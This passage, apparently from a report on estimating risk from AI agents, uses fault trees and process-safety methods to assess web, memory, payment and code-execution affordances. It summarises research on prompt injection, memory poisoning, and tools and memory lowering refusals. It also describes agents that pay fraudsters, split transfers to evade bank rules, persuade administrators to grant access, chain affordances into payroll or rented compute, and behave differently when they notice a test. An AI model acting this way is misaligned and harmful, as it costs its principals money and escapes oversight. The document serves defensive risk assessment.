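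### Assuming that ignition will happen

Many safety engineers conclude from accidents of this kind that, when deciding how much protection a place needs, they should assume anything flammable will ignite. *Conditional Modifiers and Enabling Events* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) paraphrases a remark by Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer who wrote widely on accidents, that ignition sources are free and nature supplies them. The paper gives the example of a welding permit issued when nothing flammable was nearby. Conditions in the plant then changed, and flammable material reached the sparks.

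Bridges and Dowell helped create layer of protection analysis. With a co-author, they list ignition probabilities that an analyst might use in it.

| Release | Probability of ignition | Reason or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment breaks from high pressure, high temperature, crevice corrosion or metal fatigue | 1 | Electrical equipment attached to it is assumed to break too and provide the spark |
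| Overflow, or a leak from steady corrosion or erosion, inside a Division 1 area | 0.01 | Becomes 1 if liquid can flow out of the area, and usually for gas or vapour |
| The same inside a Division 2 area | 0.1 | Becomes 1 if liquid or vapour can leave the area |
| Overflow of flammable liquid within 50 feet of a busy road | 1 | Passing vehicles can ignite the vapour |
| Overflow of a less volatile, "combustible" liquid, below its boiling point, near such a road | 0.01 | It gives off less vapour |
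| Any release at a site without excellent control of changes | 1 | A change may have defeated the precautions against ignition |

Division 1 has the lower figure even though an explosive mixture is more likely there. Because of that danger, the equipment has to meet stricter rules, so it is less likely to ignite a leak. The 0.01 holds only as long as people keep ordinary lamps and motors out, which is why the table has its last row.

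Bridges and colleagues provide these figures but recommend never using them to reduce a risk estimate. They argue that nobody can measure the probability of ignition for the particular accident under study, and that estimates below 1 have proved wrong in some catastrophes. They also think an analyst is far more likely to misuse the number and grossly underestimate the risk than to go badly wrong by rating the release as severe. This is part of a wider case against taking credit for conditions that nobody tests.

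Many leaks never ignite, so assuming ignition overestimates the number of fires. If one leak in ten ignites, the estimate will be ten times too high. That error is tolerable when deciding whether a plant has enough protection, because an overestimate only leads to some unnecessary equipment. It is less tolerable when deciding how to spend a safety budget. If the probability of ignition is fixed at 1, better control of sparks appears to achieve nothing, although NASA was surely right to protect its wiring. Assuming ignition is therefore a good rule for deciding how much protection to build, but not for predicting fires or deciding whether to control sparks.

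In a chemical plant, the leak is usually the initiating event, and ignition comes later as a conditional modifier. In Apollo 1, the fuel and oxygen had been in place for hours, and the suspected arc was the initiating event. In both cases, the advice is to assume that ignition will occur and to limit what could burn. For the purchasing agent, this means assuming that it will eventually obey a planted instruction and asking how much money it could then send.

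### Whether an AI failure is like a spark

In November 2025, Stix and colleagues made a similar argument about losing control of AI. They expect economic and strategic pressure to put more capable systems into higher-stakes work, with wider affordances and permissions. They think that unless people handle this carefully, society will probably reach a state of vulnerability, in which a catalyst is all that is needed for loss of control.

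Misalignment could be the catalyst, but Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers solved alignment completely, an ordinary malfunction could still be one, since it is hard to guarantee in advance that a system will never malfunction. They conclude that society is very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever and would have to hold the vulnerability in "perennial suspension" with monitoring, technical constraints and emergency plans.

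They give no probabilities, and the step from "nobody can rule it out" to "it will eventually happen" needs one. Suppose the chance of a catalyst is h in each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one in n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

With h at 1 per cent, this is about 10 per cent after ten years and 63 per cent after a hundred, and it approaches certainty as n grows. But h might fall as engineers learn. If it starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, the chance of ever seeing a catalyst levels off at about 19 per cent, even though the chance in any given year never reaches zero. So a catalyst is eventually certain only if h stays above some fixed level or falls slowly enough. That may well be the case, particularly if developers keep replacing systems they understand with new ones they don't, but it needs separate evidence.

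Plain malfunctions also differ from sparks. A tiny spark can start a large fire because the fire gets its energy from the fuel and spreads without guidance. An AI system that took control away from people would probably need to carry out many steps well, and most malfunctions, such as a crash or a garbled plan, make a system worse at that. The dangerous ones leave the system competent but give it the wrong goal, for example by corrupting an instruction so that it reverses the goal. These are possible, but they must be a small fraction of all malfunctions.

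Stix and colleagues could answer that they define the state of vulnerability as one in which a catalyst is enough. But this definition only shifts the difficulty. If almost any malfunction would be enough, the systems must have extraordinary access to critical machinery, and it is less certain that society will ever grant that access. If only rare malfunctions would be enough, society may reach the vulnerable state sooner, but a catalyst may take much longer to occur.

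The argument is stronger for smaller harms. Stix and colleagues separate "deviation", which causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, from two kinds of loss of control. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, while "strict" loss of control is permanent and could include human extinction. Deviations need little access and can follow from everyday faults, so it makes sense to treat them as certain in the long run. For extinction, the same reasoning supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody should build a system whose safety depends entirely on a catalyst never occurring. That conclusion would have been enough for NASA's officials to treat the rehearsal as hazardous.

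### Where the comparison with fire fails

A fire can improve its own conditions, but only after it has started, and only by damaging whatever happens to be near. A room fire often breaks the windows and lets in fresh air, and in Apollo 1 burst pipes kept feeding oxygen and coolant to the flames. A capable AI system could work out which affordance it lacked and ask for it, so it may be able to acquire affordances that nobody meant it to have. Stix and colleagues expect future systems to be capable of manipulating poorly informed users into granting such affordances.

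This matters for the arithmetic, because it means that the condition and the direct cause may not be independent. Suppose again that the firm connects the payment account only on Fridays, so that p is 0.2 for an instruction that works only when the agent reads it. Now suppose the instruction also tells the agent to ask an administrator for access, and that this works on a fraction a of the other days. Then

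p = 0.2 + 0.8a.

If a is 0.25, p is 0.4, twice the figure the firm would get from its calendar. A persuasive message and a busy administrator are enough for this to happen, even if the agent has no ambitions of its own.

Deliberate attacks are more like arson than accidental fires, because attackers can choose their timing. A fraudster who knows about the Friday schedule can plant the instruction on Thursday night. Grading a place by how often the dangerous condition holds works for accidents, but it can badly understate the risk from attackers.

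Fire is also easier to rehearse. The Apollo investigators burned a full-scale mock-up of the cabin, and the duration and pressure closely matched those of the real fire. They warned that laboratory tests on small samples could mislead, and the same applies to testing a model without the tools it will have in use. But even a full-scale test of an AI agent may miss something, because the agent may behave differently if it can tell that the payment account is a dummy.

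The largest difference is that the useful property of an affordance is often also the dangerous one, so people can't remove one and keep the other. NASA could replace the nylon in the spacecraft with fibreglass because the nylon was there to hold objects in place, and fibreglass could do that too. The purchasing agent can pay a fraudster only because it can pay suppliers, and without that ability it couldn't do its job. The payment account is more like the oxygen, which the astronauts had to breathe. NASA kept the oxygen but used less of it on the pad. The firm could likewise keep the account but have the bank block payments to anyone except known suppliers.

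## Listing a system's affordances and what each one amplifies

The firm can limit how the purchasing agent uses an affordance only if it knows the agent has that affordance. The firm knows about the payment account because someone had to connect it, but it may not know that the web connection it set up for looking up prices can also send messages, or that the machine where the agent runs its scripts holds a password to the firm's accounting system. An assessment therefore needs to list everything the agent can use, including access the firm didn't intend to give it.

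### Making the inventory

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 128 papers on agent security, provides a useful template. It describes an agent along seven dimensions and gives three example levels for each. For memory, the levels are none, within one session, and across sessions. For action, they are replying only, also retrieving information, and also changing things in the outside world. The other dimensions are the agent's reliance on outside data, the sensitivity of the data it can reach, its choice of tools, its user interface, and whether its developers or the model decide the order of its steps.

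The purchasing agent is at the highest level for both memory and action. But so is an agent that remembers its user's name and edits one spreadsheet, so the levels are too coarse for estimating harm. For each affordance, the assessor also needs to know:

- what it technically allows
- what the agent has permission to do with it, and what enforces that permission
- how much of it there is, such as the balance in an account or the number of people in an address book
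- what other affordances it could lead to

The assessor should take these facts from the running system, because design documents often leave things out. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, explains that an agent's tools inherit whatever authority is present where they run. The agent can use any passwords, access tokens or network connections there, even if nobody listed them as tools.

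The next step is to work out which part of the loss each affordance changes. In the formula f × p × s, the average loss s can be broken down further. If every loss in an incident is the same size,

s = n × r × m × (1 − c),

where n is the number of people or accounts that the failure affects, r is the number of times the harm happens to each before someone stops it, m is the loss each time, and c is the share that the victims recover. Internet access mainly raises n. Memory raises r. Payment access raises m and often lowers c. Code execution raises n or r by letting the agent do more before anyone can react, and it also makes new kinds of harm possible.

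For the purchasing agent, the inventory might begin like this:

| Affordance | What it mainly changes | A failure it makes worse | A failure it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web access | Number of people reached | The agent sends a confidential price list to outsiders | A wrong total in a report that only one buyer reads |
| Persistent memory | Duration and recurrence | The agent saves a false account number | A price that the agent misreads once and doesn't save |
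| Payment account | Money lost, and how much of it the firm can recover | The agent orders far too much | A leak of the supplier list |
| Code execution | Speed and range of actions | A script repeats one error across all open invoices | A single payment to a fraudster |

The last column stops the assessor from giving an affordance too much weight. Disconnecting the payment account would not reduce the risk of leaks, so the inventory shouldn't attribute leaks to that account.

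### How many tools let agents act

The best evidence on what agents can access comes from *How are AI agents used?*, which covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public servers, published between November 2024 and February 2026. The servers all use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. An AI model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act on the outside world, for example by editing files or sending emails. Human experts agreed with the model's classification 81 per cent of the time.

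About 36 per cent of the published tools act and 51 per cent only read, but developers disproportionately download the ones that act. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent over the 16 months, and from 21 to 71 per cent among tools from registered companies.

A download shows that someone installed a tool, but not that an agent used it. Figures were available for only 3,854 of the servers, and each download of a server had to be counted as one use of every tool on it. The trend is strong enough to hold despite considerable error, but about 90 per cent of server downloads are for software development, so it mostly describes what programmers install. The mix of tools in a hospital or a purchasing department could be quite different.

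In the same study, general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, grew from 41 to 50 per cent of downloads, and 94 per cent of the downloads of general-purpose servers involved the ability to act. These tools complicate an inventory because each can provide several affordances. A browser tool, for example, can read a page containing a planted instruction and then fill in a payment form. If the purchasing agent had such a tool and the browser had saved the firm's bank login, the agent could make payments even if nobody had connected a payment account. The assessor should therefore ask what the agent could do with each tool, rather than rely on the tool's name.

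### Internet access

A connection lets the agent turn a bad output into an email, a public post or an order. Without one, the output goes only to whoever is at the screen, who can discard it. If the purchasing agent gets a delivery date wrong in a draft, one buyer sees the mistake, but if it emails the date to 200 suppliers, n rises from 1 to 200, although the error is no worse. The connection also lets planted instructions reach the agent, which raises f, the number of direct causes.

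Experiments that switch web access on and off measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Nobody seems to have measured how web access changes an agent's reach by giving one agent the same tasks with and without it and counting the people affected.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested five small models with no outside information, with Wikipedia, and with the open web. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96 per cent when it worked alone and 68 per cent when it could search Wikipedia. With the open web, it refused 55 per cent in one agent program and 82 per cent in another. The refusal rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell less, from 96 per cent to between 85 and 89 per cent. Access also made the models more useful. On questions about Wikipedia articles, one model's average score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5.

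These models are old and small, so current ones may respond differently. But *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in 11 larger and mostly newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. The researchers gave the models harmful requests with pictures, such as a photograph of a pickpocket with a question about how to do the same. Each model answered with and without four tools for zooming in on the picture, labeling it, reading text in it and running Python code.

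All 11 models refused less often when they had the tools, by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For the five proprietary models, the rate of failing to refuse rose from 22.1 to 26.3 per cent.

Takehi and colleagues suggest that these failures happen because, as tool results accumulate, the model loses track of what made the original request harmful. Failures became more common as the number of tool calls rose, and repeating the request just before the final answer made the models refuse more often. Misleading tool results do not seem to be the cause, since the failure rate was 34.0 per cent with the real zoom tool and 34.2 per cent with a fake that returned the original picture.

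This complicates the division between conditions and causes. Web access is an enabling condition for a harmful email, since the agent can't send one without it. But these results suggest that access to tools can also make the model more likely to fail. An assessor who measures a model's failure rate without tools and uses that rate as f for an agent that has them will probably underestimate the risk.

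Some failures don't need the connection at all. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven small open models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a relevant web page and a tool for fetching it. They split the chance of a harmful answer according to whether the model used the tool:

P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm if it calls) + P(no call) × P(harm if it doesn't).

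The first product averaged about 44 per cent across the models and the second about 11 per cent, but the models varied widely. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8 per cent of the requests but gave a harmful answer to 67.2 per cent, mostly using information from its training. Two Llama models gave no harmful answers without the tool.

Removing the tool might not prevent all of the 44 per cent, because a model that could no longer fetch the page might still answer some of those requests harmfully from what it learned in training. The tool was available throughout, so only a test with and without it would show how many requests the model would still answer harmfully.

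### Persistent memory

When a session ends, an agent without persistent memory loses any mistake it has picked up. An agent with memory can save the mistake, load it in a later session and act on it again. For the purchasing agent, suppose a false account number affects a weekly order of $500, and after each payment there is a probability d that the firm notices. The first payment certainly happens, the second happens if the firm missed the first, and so on, so the expected number of payments is

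r = 1 + (1 − d) + (1 − d)² + … = 1/d.

If d is 0.25, the firm makes four payments on average and loses $2,000 instead of $500. Better checking reduces r, but extra security around the web page won't help once the agent has saved the number.

Memory can separate harm from its source by letting an attack take effect long after it is over. An agent may store an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference and follow it in a later session, after the page it came from is gone (*MemHarmBench*, 2026). *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) confirms this on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, where every class of attack that got false information into memory influenced some later sessions without further action by the attacker.

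The Hermes agent accepted one kind of false information in 64.5 per cent of attempts, while OpenClaw accepted it in 8.3 per cent. Hermes has looser rules about what to save, and it loads its saved memory into the model's instructions at the start of each session. Writing only "persistent memory" in the inventory would hide this difference. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls over writing, retention, retrieval and deletion, which make good headings for the entry. The assessor should look up what the product saves by default, how long it keeps that information, when it loads it and who can delete it.

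Researchers have studied memory with on-off experiments more than the other three affordances. In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026) gave an agent several tasks of 300 questions each, with and without its stored memories:

| Task | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| A stored claim conflicts with the evidence provided: share of answers that the claim misled | 91.7% | 0% |
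| Factual questions, where the user's stored preferences are irrelevant: share correct | 56.2% | 75.3% |
| Questions that call for the user's preferences: share correct | 66.3% | 1.0% |

The top row is the least useful for judging the size of memory's effect, even though its contrast is the most striking. An agent with no stored claim can't be misled by one, so the figure without memory was bound to be close to zero. The factual questions are a fairer comparison because the agent could get them wrong with or without memory. It got about 25 per cent wrong without memory and 44 per cent with it, so memory added about 19 of the 44 percentage points of error. The bottom row shows why people keep memory on.

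Liu and Ding also tried filtering the memories before the agent saw them. One filter brought accuracy on the factual questions back up to 75.9 per cent, but the agent was still misled in 84 per cent of its answers in the conflict task. The filter also lowered accuracy on the personal questions from 66.3 to 60.3 per cent.

Memory can make an agent less safe even without an attacker. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent store lessons in memory from three rounds of ordinary programming work. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of those requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

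In another test by Shao and colleagues, seven models handled customer service, sales, medical and financial cases. Without memory, the models never acted against the interests of the user or the business. When they could see records of past actions and their ratings, leading models acted against those interests in more than 60 per cent of cases. The researchers wrote the records by hand for 40 cases, so the figure shows what memory can do under unfavourable conditions, not how often this happens in practice.

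In another test, a service agent behaved stably for the first 50 or so of 100 simulated conversations and then suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. An assessor who tested the agent only in its early conversations would have missed the problem, because the harm depended on a conclusion the agent hadn't yet saved.

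The formula for r assumes that the chance of repeating a mistake stays the same, but results from *MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggest that it can rise or fall. The study tested models over three rounds, adding each answer to memory before the next round. When a simulated user praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers, DeepSeek-V3.2's share of unsafe responses on tasks with tools rose from 73.5 per cent in the first round to 94.0 per cent in the third. Without the biased user, one Qwen model's share on written questions fell from 84.2 to 79.6 per cent. A control group without memory was significantly safer.

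Deliberately corrupting the memory has large effects. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) reports tests on OpenClaw with several models. With clean stored information, attempts to get the agent to take harmful actions succeeded between 10.0 and 36.7 per cent of the time, depending on the model. With corrupted information, the highest rate was 89.2 per cent. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model with clean information, the rate rose from 10.0 to 44.2 per cent on average. The tests compared clean with corrupted memory, so they don't show how the agent would behave with no memory.

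A longer history offers some protection, because true records compete with false ones. In *MemPoison* (2026), increasing the history from 50 to 500 records lowered the measured rate of corruption by 11 to 25 percentage points. The rate was still 39 to 44 per cent, and accuracy with clean memory also fell slightly.

How often memory corruption works is a poor guide to how much damage it does. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (2026) compares ways of choosing which false memory to plant. Compared with a random choice, choosing the memories most likely to work raised the success rate by 17.8 percentage points but raised the resulting loss by only 0.013 on the paper's scale. Choosing for severity raised the loss by 0.100. In the loss formula, f and s can change separately, so the firm needs more than a test's success rate to estimate how much money it might lose.

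### Payment

An agent that can't make payments can still give advice that loses someone money, but a person has to make the payment and may notice the mistake first. Giving the agent a payment account removes this check, so the agent can act on a mistake immediately and spend up to the account's balance and any credit.

The type of payment determines how much of the money a firm can recover. A bank may be able to reverse a card payment, but most cryptocurrency transfers are final. The inventory should record the payment type alongside the balance, since a firm that recovers half the money loses half as much as one that recovers nothing.

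Payment tools have become much more common. *How are AI agents used?* counts 47 public servers that could make payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, with a trend towards cryptocurrency. Agents can now use x402, a protocol for paying automatically for a single web request, to buy data a fraction of a cent at a time. These developments show what agents can be equipped to buy, but not what a particular product allows by default, so the assessor has to check that product's current settings.

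The closest thing to an on-off experiment is a simulation of 1,500 runs by Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*. They gave two older open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, a series of ordinary transfer requests and a bank's rules, which forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum into smaller ones. In one condition the models could only reply in text, and in the others they could call a transfer tool.

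In one example, a user asked for a $2,000 transfer, describing it as an internal correction. The model refused when it could only reply in text, but when it had the tool, it made two transfers of $1,000. Llama 3.1 broke the rules or tried to in 85 per cent of runs with ambiguous requests like this one and 63 per cent of runs with plain requests. Mistral 7B did so in 76 per cent of the ambiguous runs and none of the plain ones.

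The paper calls tool access a primary driver of misalignment, but its design can't establish that, because models in the text condition had no transfer tool and so couldn't make forbidden transfers. The experiment compares what the models said with what they did, and it's still good evidence that refusals in a chat window are a poor guide to an agent's actions. Similarly, Nawal and colleagues found that in about a third of the cases where a model used their web tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal.

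The simulation also shows how much a firm can miss by counting only completed payments. Among runs that required some arithmetic, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82 per cent when the bank blocked them, but completed a violation in only 41 per cent when the bank allowed them.

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) provides the best evidence on agents that handle real money. It tested 12 models on 80 tasks each, such as valuing a group of companies from data that the agent had to buy. The agents made real, final payments in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The sellers were simulated, and some charged more than the listed price or asked for payment twice.

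Of the 960 runs, 175 failed, and 119 of the failures involved a payment or budget error. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for something it had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon failed only one task each and made no payment or budget errors. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests for a second payment, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine.

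These results make it hard to give a single figure for how dangerous a payment account is. A firm that replaced Opus with Sonnet to save money would keep the same affordances, but its agent would become far easier to cheat. The inventory's payment entry should therefore name the model that uses the account.

The budgets in the trial's published examples were only a few cents, and agents might be more careful, or attract more determined fraudsters, with larger sums. Chen and colleagues ran each task once per model, and they work for BlockRun, a company that sells access to AI models and operated the system used in the test. Every agent had a wallet, so the trial can't show how much harm the wallet added. Some of the harm clearly had nothing to do with the wallet, since 25 of the 175 failures were mainly wrong final answers and another eight were unfinished tasks, both of which an agent without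 money can also produce. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with the same models and tasks but with a person approving or making the purchases.

### Code execution

Most tools do one thing, such as searching or making payments, so the assessor can list what could go wrong with each. Being able to run code increases the range of actions open to an agent, because it can then do anything that a program on that machine could do, including actions that no other tool on the list provides.

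Greater speed can increase the loss because the agent completes more actions before people react. The number it completes is its rate of action multiplied by the reaction time, up to the number of actions available to it. Suppose the purchasing agent has 40 open invoices, all with the wrong account number, and someone notices and stops it ten minutes after it starts. If it spends two minutes filling in a form for each payment, it will have made five payments. If it runs a script that pays one invoice a second, it will have paid all 40 in less than a minute.

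Speed matters little when the harm takes a single action, such as one large payment or one leaked document. It also doesn't make the agent's judgement better or worse, so a script will pay the wrong supplier faster but won't make the agent more likely to choose that supplier.

There is less evidence on code execution than on memory or payment. Takehi and colleagues included a Python tool in their experiment, but the models had it together with three other tools, so the results don't isolate its effect. Goel ran a small test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, which could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start automated jobs. In one scenario, the agent only needed to read and write files, but it used the command tool in 40 per cent of the runs. In two others, where it ran untrusted commands or scripts, it exposed secrets every time.

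Each of those figures comes from ten runs. Goel then repeated the tests with simple defences, one of which was to remove the command tool. This resembles an on-off experiment, but the unnecessary use of commands was bound to stop once the agent had no command tool. A more informative test would count a harm that the agent could cause with or without code, such as wrong payments, and compare the two totals. No such experiment seems to exist.

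### Affordances that lead to other affordances

Code execution matters most when the agent also has a network connection, because it can then use what it finds on one machine to reach others. Goel describes a coding agent that runs in a container, a closed-off environment, with passwords and access to internal services. Any command the agent runs can use them. If the agent can also start the firm's automated software builds, those jobs may run with permission to change live systems, even though the agent's own container has no such permission. All of this can happen when every part works as its designers intended.

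Agents can also add to their own tools. Shao and colleagues asked agents based on eight models to create a tool for one task and then reuse it where security mattered. On average, 65.5 per cent of the test cases ended unsafely, either because the tool had a weakness or because the agent used it carelessly. When the agents considered software from the internet with hidden malicious code, the best model rejected only 7.3 per cent of it. An explicit instruction to check for danger raised this to 69 per cent.

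*How are AI agents used?* finds signs of AI assistance in 62 per cent of new tool servers in February 2026, up from 6 per cent in January 2025. A person was probably still in charge in most of these cases, but the increase means the supply of tools no longer depends on how fast people can write them.

An inventory of current affordances will therefore miss some that the agent could obtain. To find the rest, the assessor can extend the list in rounds:

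1. List every affordance that the agent has now.
2. For each one, and for each combination, ask what else the agent could get by using it. Include anything it could get by asking a person.
3. Add the answers to the list.
4. Repeat with the longer list until a round adds nothing new.

In symbols, let A₀ be the affordances that the agent starts with, and let each rule X → y mean that an agent with all the affordances in X could obtain y. Then

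Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ ∪ {y : there is a rule X → y with X ⊆ Aₖ}.

The process ends when Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ. If the assessor is considering N possible affordances, the process must end within N rounds, because every round before the last adds at least one. Combinations are important because some affordances appear only when the agent has two others at once. For example, a stored password is useful only to an agent that can also run a command or open a login page.

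For the purchasing agent, the rounds might go like this:

| Round | New affordance | How the agent could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Web access, memory, payment account, code execution | The firm granted them |
| 1 | The accounting system | The machine that runs the agent's scripts holds a password for it |
| 1 | Rented computing power | The agent can open an account online and pay for it |
| 2 | Payroll payments | The accounting system can send them |
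| 2 | Other AI agents | They can run on the rented computers |
| 3 | Nothing new | The other agents have only the access that the purchasing agent gives them |

The payroll payments would be easy to miss because they are two steps away from anything the firm granted. They could also be the largest item in the inventory if the payroll is much bigger than the balance in the agent's own account.

Which entries belong in the table also depends on how restrictions are enforced. If the bank blocks payments to anyone except known suppliers, the agent can't use the account to rent computers, so the rented computers and the other agents should both be removed from the table. If the only barrier is an instruction not to rent computers, both should stay in it.

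A rule can also depend on people. If the firm connects the payment account only on Fridays, but an administrator might connect it on other days when asked, the inventory should include payment access all week. The inventory records only what is possible, so the agent's chance of persuading the administrator belongs in the estimate of p.

A long list doesn't necessarily mean a high risk. The rows for rented computers and other agents come from reasoning about what the tools allow, and the table doesn't include an estimate of how often an agent would try those actions. Each step in a chain may be unlikely, and the whole chain is usually even less likely. A planted instruction that spells out the whole chain is an exception, because the agent then has to make only one mistake, obeying it.

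The assessor can also stop too early, because the procedure finds only the rules they think of. Someone who doesn't know about the stored password will finish after fewer rounds and believe the list is complete. Searching the machine for passwords and open connections is more reliable than memory, and a second assessor may find more to add.

When an agent writes its own tools, nobody can list every program it might write. The assessor can instead list the limits on those programs, such as which files they can open, which addresses they can contact and which passwords they can read.

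Replacing the model can change what the system is able to do, even if the firm changes nothing else. A weak model might never work out what a password within its reach opens, while a stronger one might find out in its first session. The firm should therefore repeat the procedure whenever it replaces the model, adds a tool, stores a new password on the machine or gives the agent's account wider permissions.

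## Placing conditions in a fault tree

A fault tree shows how the affordances in the purchasing agent's inventory combine with errors and attacks to cause a loss, which the inventory alone doesn't show.

Engineers in American aerospace and missile programmes were using fault trees by the mid-1960s, but NASA was slow to adopt them. Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation put the chance of sending astronauts to the Moon and returning them safely so low that NASA largely avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) later set out the fault tree method for the agency.

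### Working backwards from one event

An analyst starts with the top event, the unwanted event that the tree is meant to explain, and asks what could immediately cause it. They ask the same question about each cause and stop at events that need no further explanation. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise taking small steps. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. An analyst who jumps straight to a burst water main may overlook a blocked tap.

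The top event must be specific enough that it either happens or doesn't. In the firm's tree, it is an unauthorised payment by the agent, meaning one the firm did not want to make, whether to a fraudster or for a mistaken order. A leak of the supplier list would need its own tree.

Logic gates connect the events. The output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs do. The inputs to an OR gate are more specific versions of its output. For example, a valve may be closed because of a hardware fault, human error or testing. The inputs to an AND gate are different events that together produce the output.

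Suppose the firm has one safeguard against payments below its spending cap. This is an approval check, in which an employee looks at each new payee or order before the first payment. The tree is then:

- Unauthorised payment (AND gate)
  - The agent attempts a wrong payment (OR gate)
    - The agent makes an error of its own
    - A web page hijacks the agent, which needs web access (INHIBIT gate, explained below)
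  - The agent can make payments
  - The approval check fails

The ability to pay appears once, above the point where errors and hijacks divide, because both need it.

When the agent pays a fraudster, the payment account is working properly. Stamatelatos and colleagues cover such cases by distinguishing failures from faults, which are a broader category. Their example is a drawbridge that opens at the wrong moment because its attendant gave the command. The bridge worked properly, so it did not fail, but its opening is still a fault. The transfer to the fraudster is the same kind of fault.

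Fault tree analysis also has a "No Miracles Rule". If a component would pass a fault along by working normally, the analyst must assume that it works normally. The firm therefore can't assume that the bank's website will happen to be down when the agent tries to pay a fraudster. If a component would stop the fault by working normally, as the approval check would, the tree must include the component's failure.

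This is why an assessor can't build a tree by joining the entries in a hazard list. Stamatelatos and colleagues call it bad practice to patch together tables of component failures and their effects, because the tables don't show how the failures relate or whether one includes another.

### Two ways to draw an enabling condition

The INHIBIT gate has one input and produces its output only "in the presence of an enabling condition". Analysts draw it as a hexagon, with the condition in an ellipse on its right. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of a chemical reaction that goes to completion only if a catalyst is present. The reagents are the input and the catalyst is the enabling condition. (Stix and colleagues use "catalyst" in the opposite sense, for whatever triggers a loss of control.)

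In the purchasing agent's tree, the hijack is the input and web access is the enabling condition. An INHIBIT gate uses the same arithmetic as an AND gate with two inputs, but it also shows readers which factor starts the harm and which only has to be present. The analyst should still classify the factors with the process-safety test first, because even the input to an INHIBIT gate can be a state rather than an event, as "all reagents present" is in the chemical example.

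In a variant of the gate that suits AI agents well, the ellipse contains the proportion of cases in which the input leads to the output. If the purchasing agent reads 50 planted instructions a year and obeys one in 50, the input is reading a planted instruction, the ellipse contains 0.02, and the output is one hijack a year. The tree then shows the agent's propensity to obey separately from its access to the web.

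The other symbol is the house event, named after its shape, which stands for something that analysts expect to happen in normal operation and that is not itself a fault. According to *House Event*, a page in PTC's software manual, an analyst can switch the event on, which sets its probability to 1, or off, which sets it to 0, and so disable whole branches of a tree to compare scenarios. House events work well for affordances because the firm can grant or withdraw them. Importance measures, which quantify how much the total risk depends on one factor, use similar comparisons.

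The house event needs to cover every way the agent could make a payment. According to the inventory, the agent might also be able to send payroll payments, using a password for the accounting system. If the house event is "the payment account is connected", switching it off will make the tree show zero risk of an unauthorised payment, even if the payroll route is still open. "The agent can make payments" is a better label, and the analyst can add an OR gate beneath it to show each route.

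A house event can only be true or false, so it is also unsuitable for an affordance that is available only some of the time. If the firm connects the account only on Fridays, the tree should give the connection a probability between 0 and 1.

### From cut sets to a yearly figure

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of events and conditions that is enough to produce the top event. Analysts find these sets by writing the tree as an equation, in which "+" means "or" and "·" means "and". Let T be the unauthorised payment, E the agent's own error, H the hijack, W web access, P the ability to pay and C the failure of the approval check. Then

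T = (E + H·W)·P·C = E·P·C + H·W·P·C.

The expression in the middle has the shape of the tree. Multiplying out the brackets gives the two minimal cut sets:

- the agent makes an error, it can make payments, and the approval check fails
- a web page hijacks the agent, it has web access, it can make payments, and the approval check fails

These are the same two combinations that Mackie's formula gave, with the approval check in place of the spending cap.

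To find how often each combination occurs, the firm can use the formula from layer of protection analysis:

frequency of harm = frequency of direct cause × probability of enabling condition × failure probabilities of safeguards × conditional modifiers.

The first factor is a frequency and the others are probabilities. Each probability must apply to cases where the earlier factors are present. The approval check's failure probability, for example, is the share of wrong payments it misses, not the share of all payments.

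Suppose the agent's own errors occur once a year, and hijacks occur once a year while the agent has web access. It has web access and the ability to pay all year, so each condition has a probability of 1. The approval check fails in 0.1 of cases. No conditional modifiers apply, because the firm is counting payments, not money permanently lost.

| Direct cause | Frequency per year | Enabling conditions | Approval check fails | Unauthorised payments per year |
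|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own error | 1 | Ability to pay: 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hijack through a web page | 1 | Web access: 1; ability to pay: 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2 | | | 0.2 |

The firm should expect 0.2 unauthorised payments a year, or one every five years, before counting any repeats.

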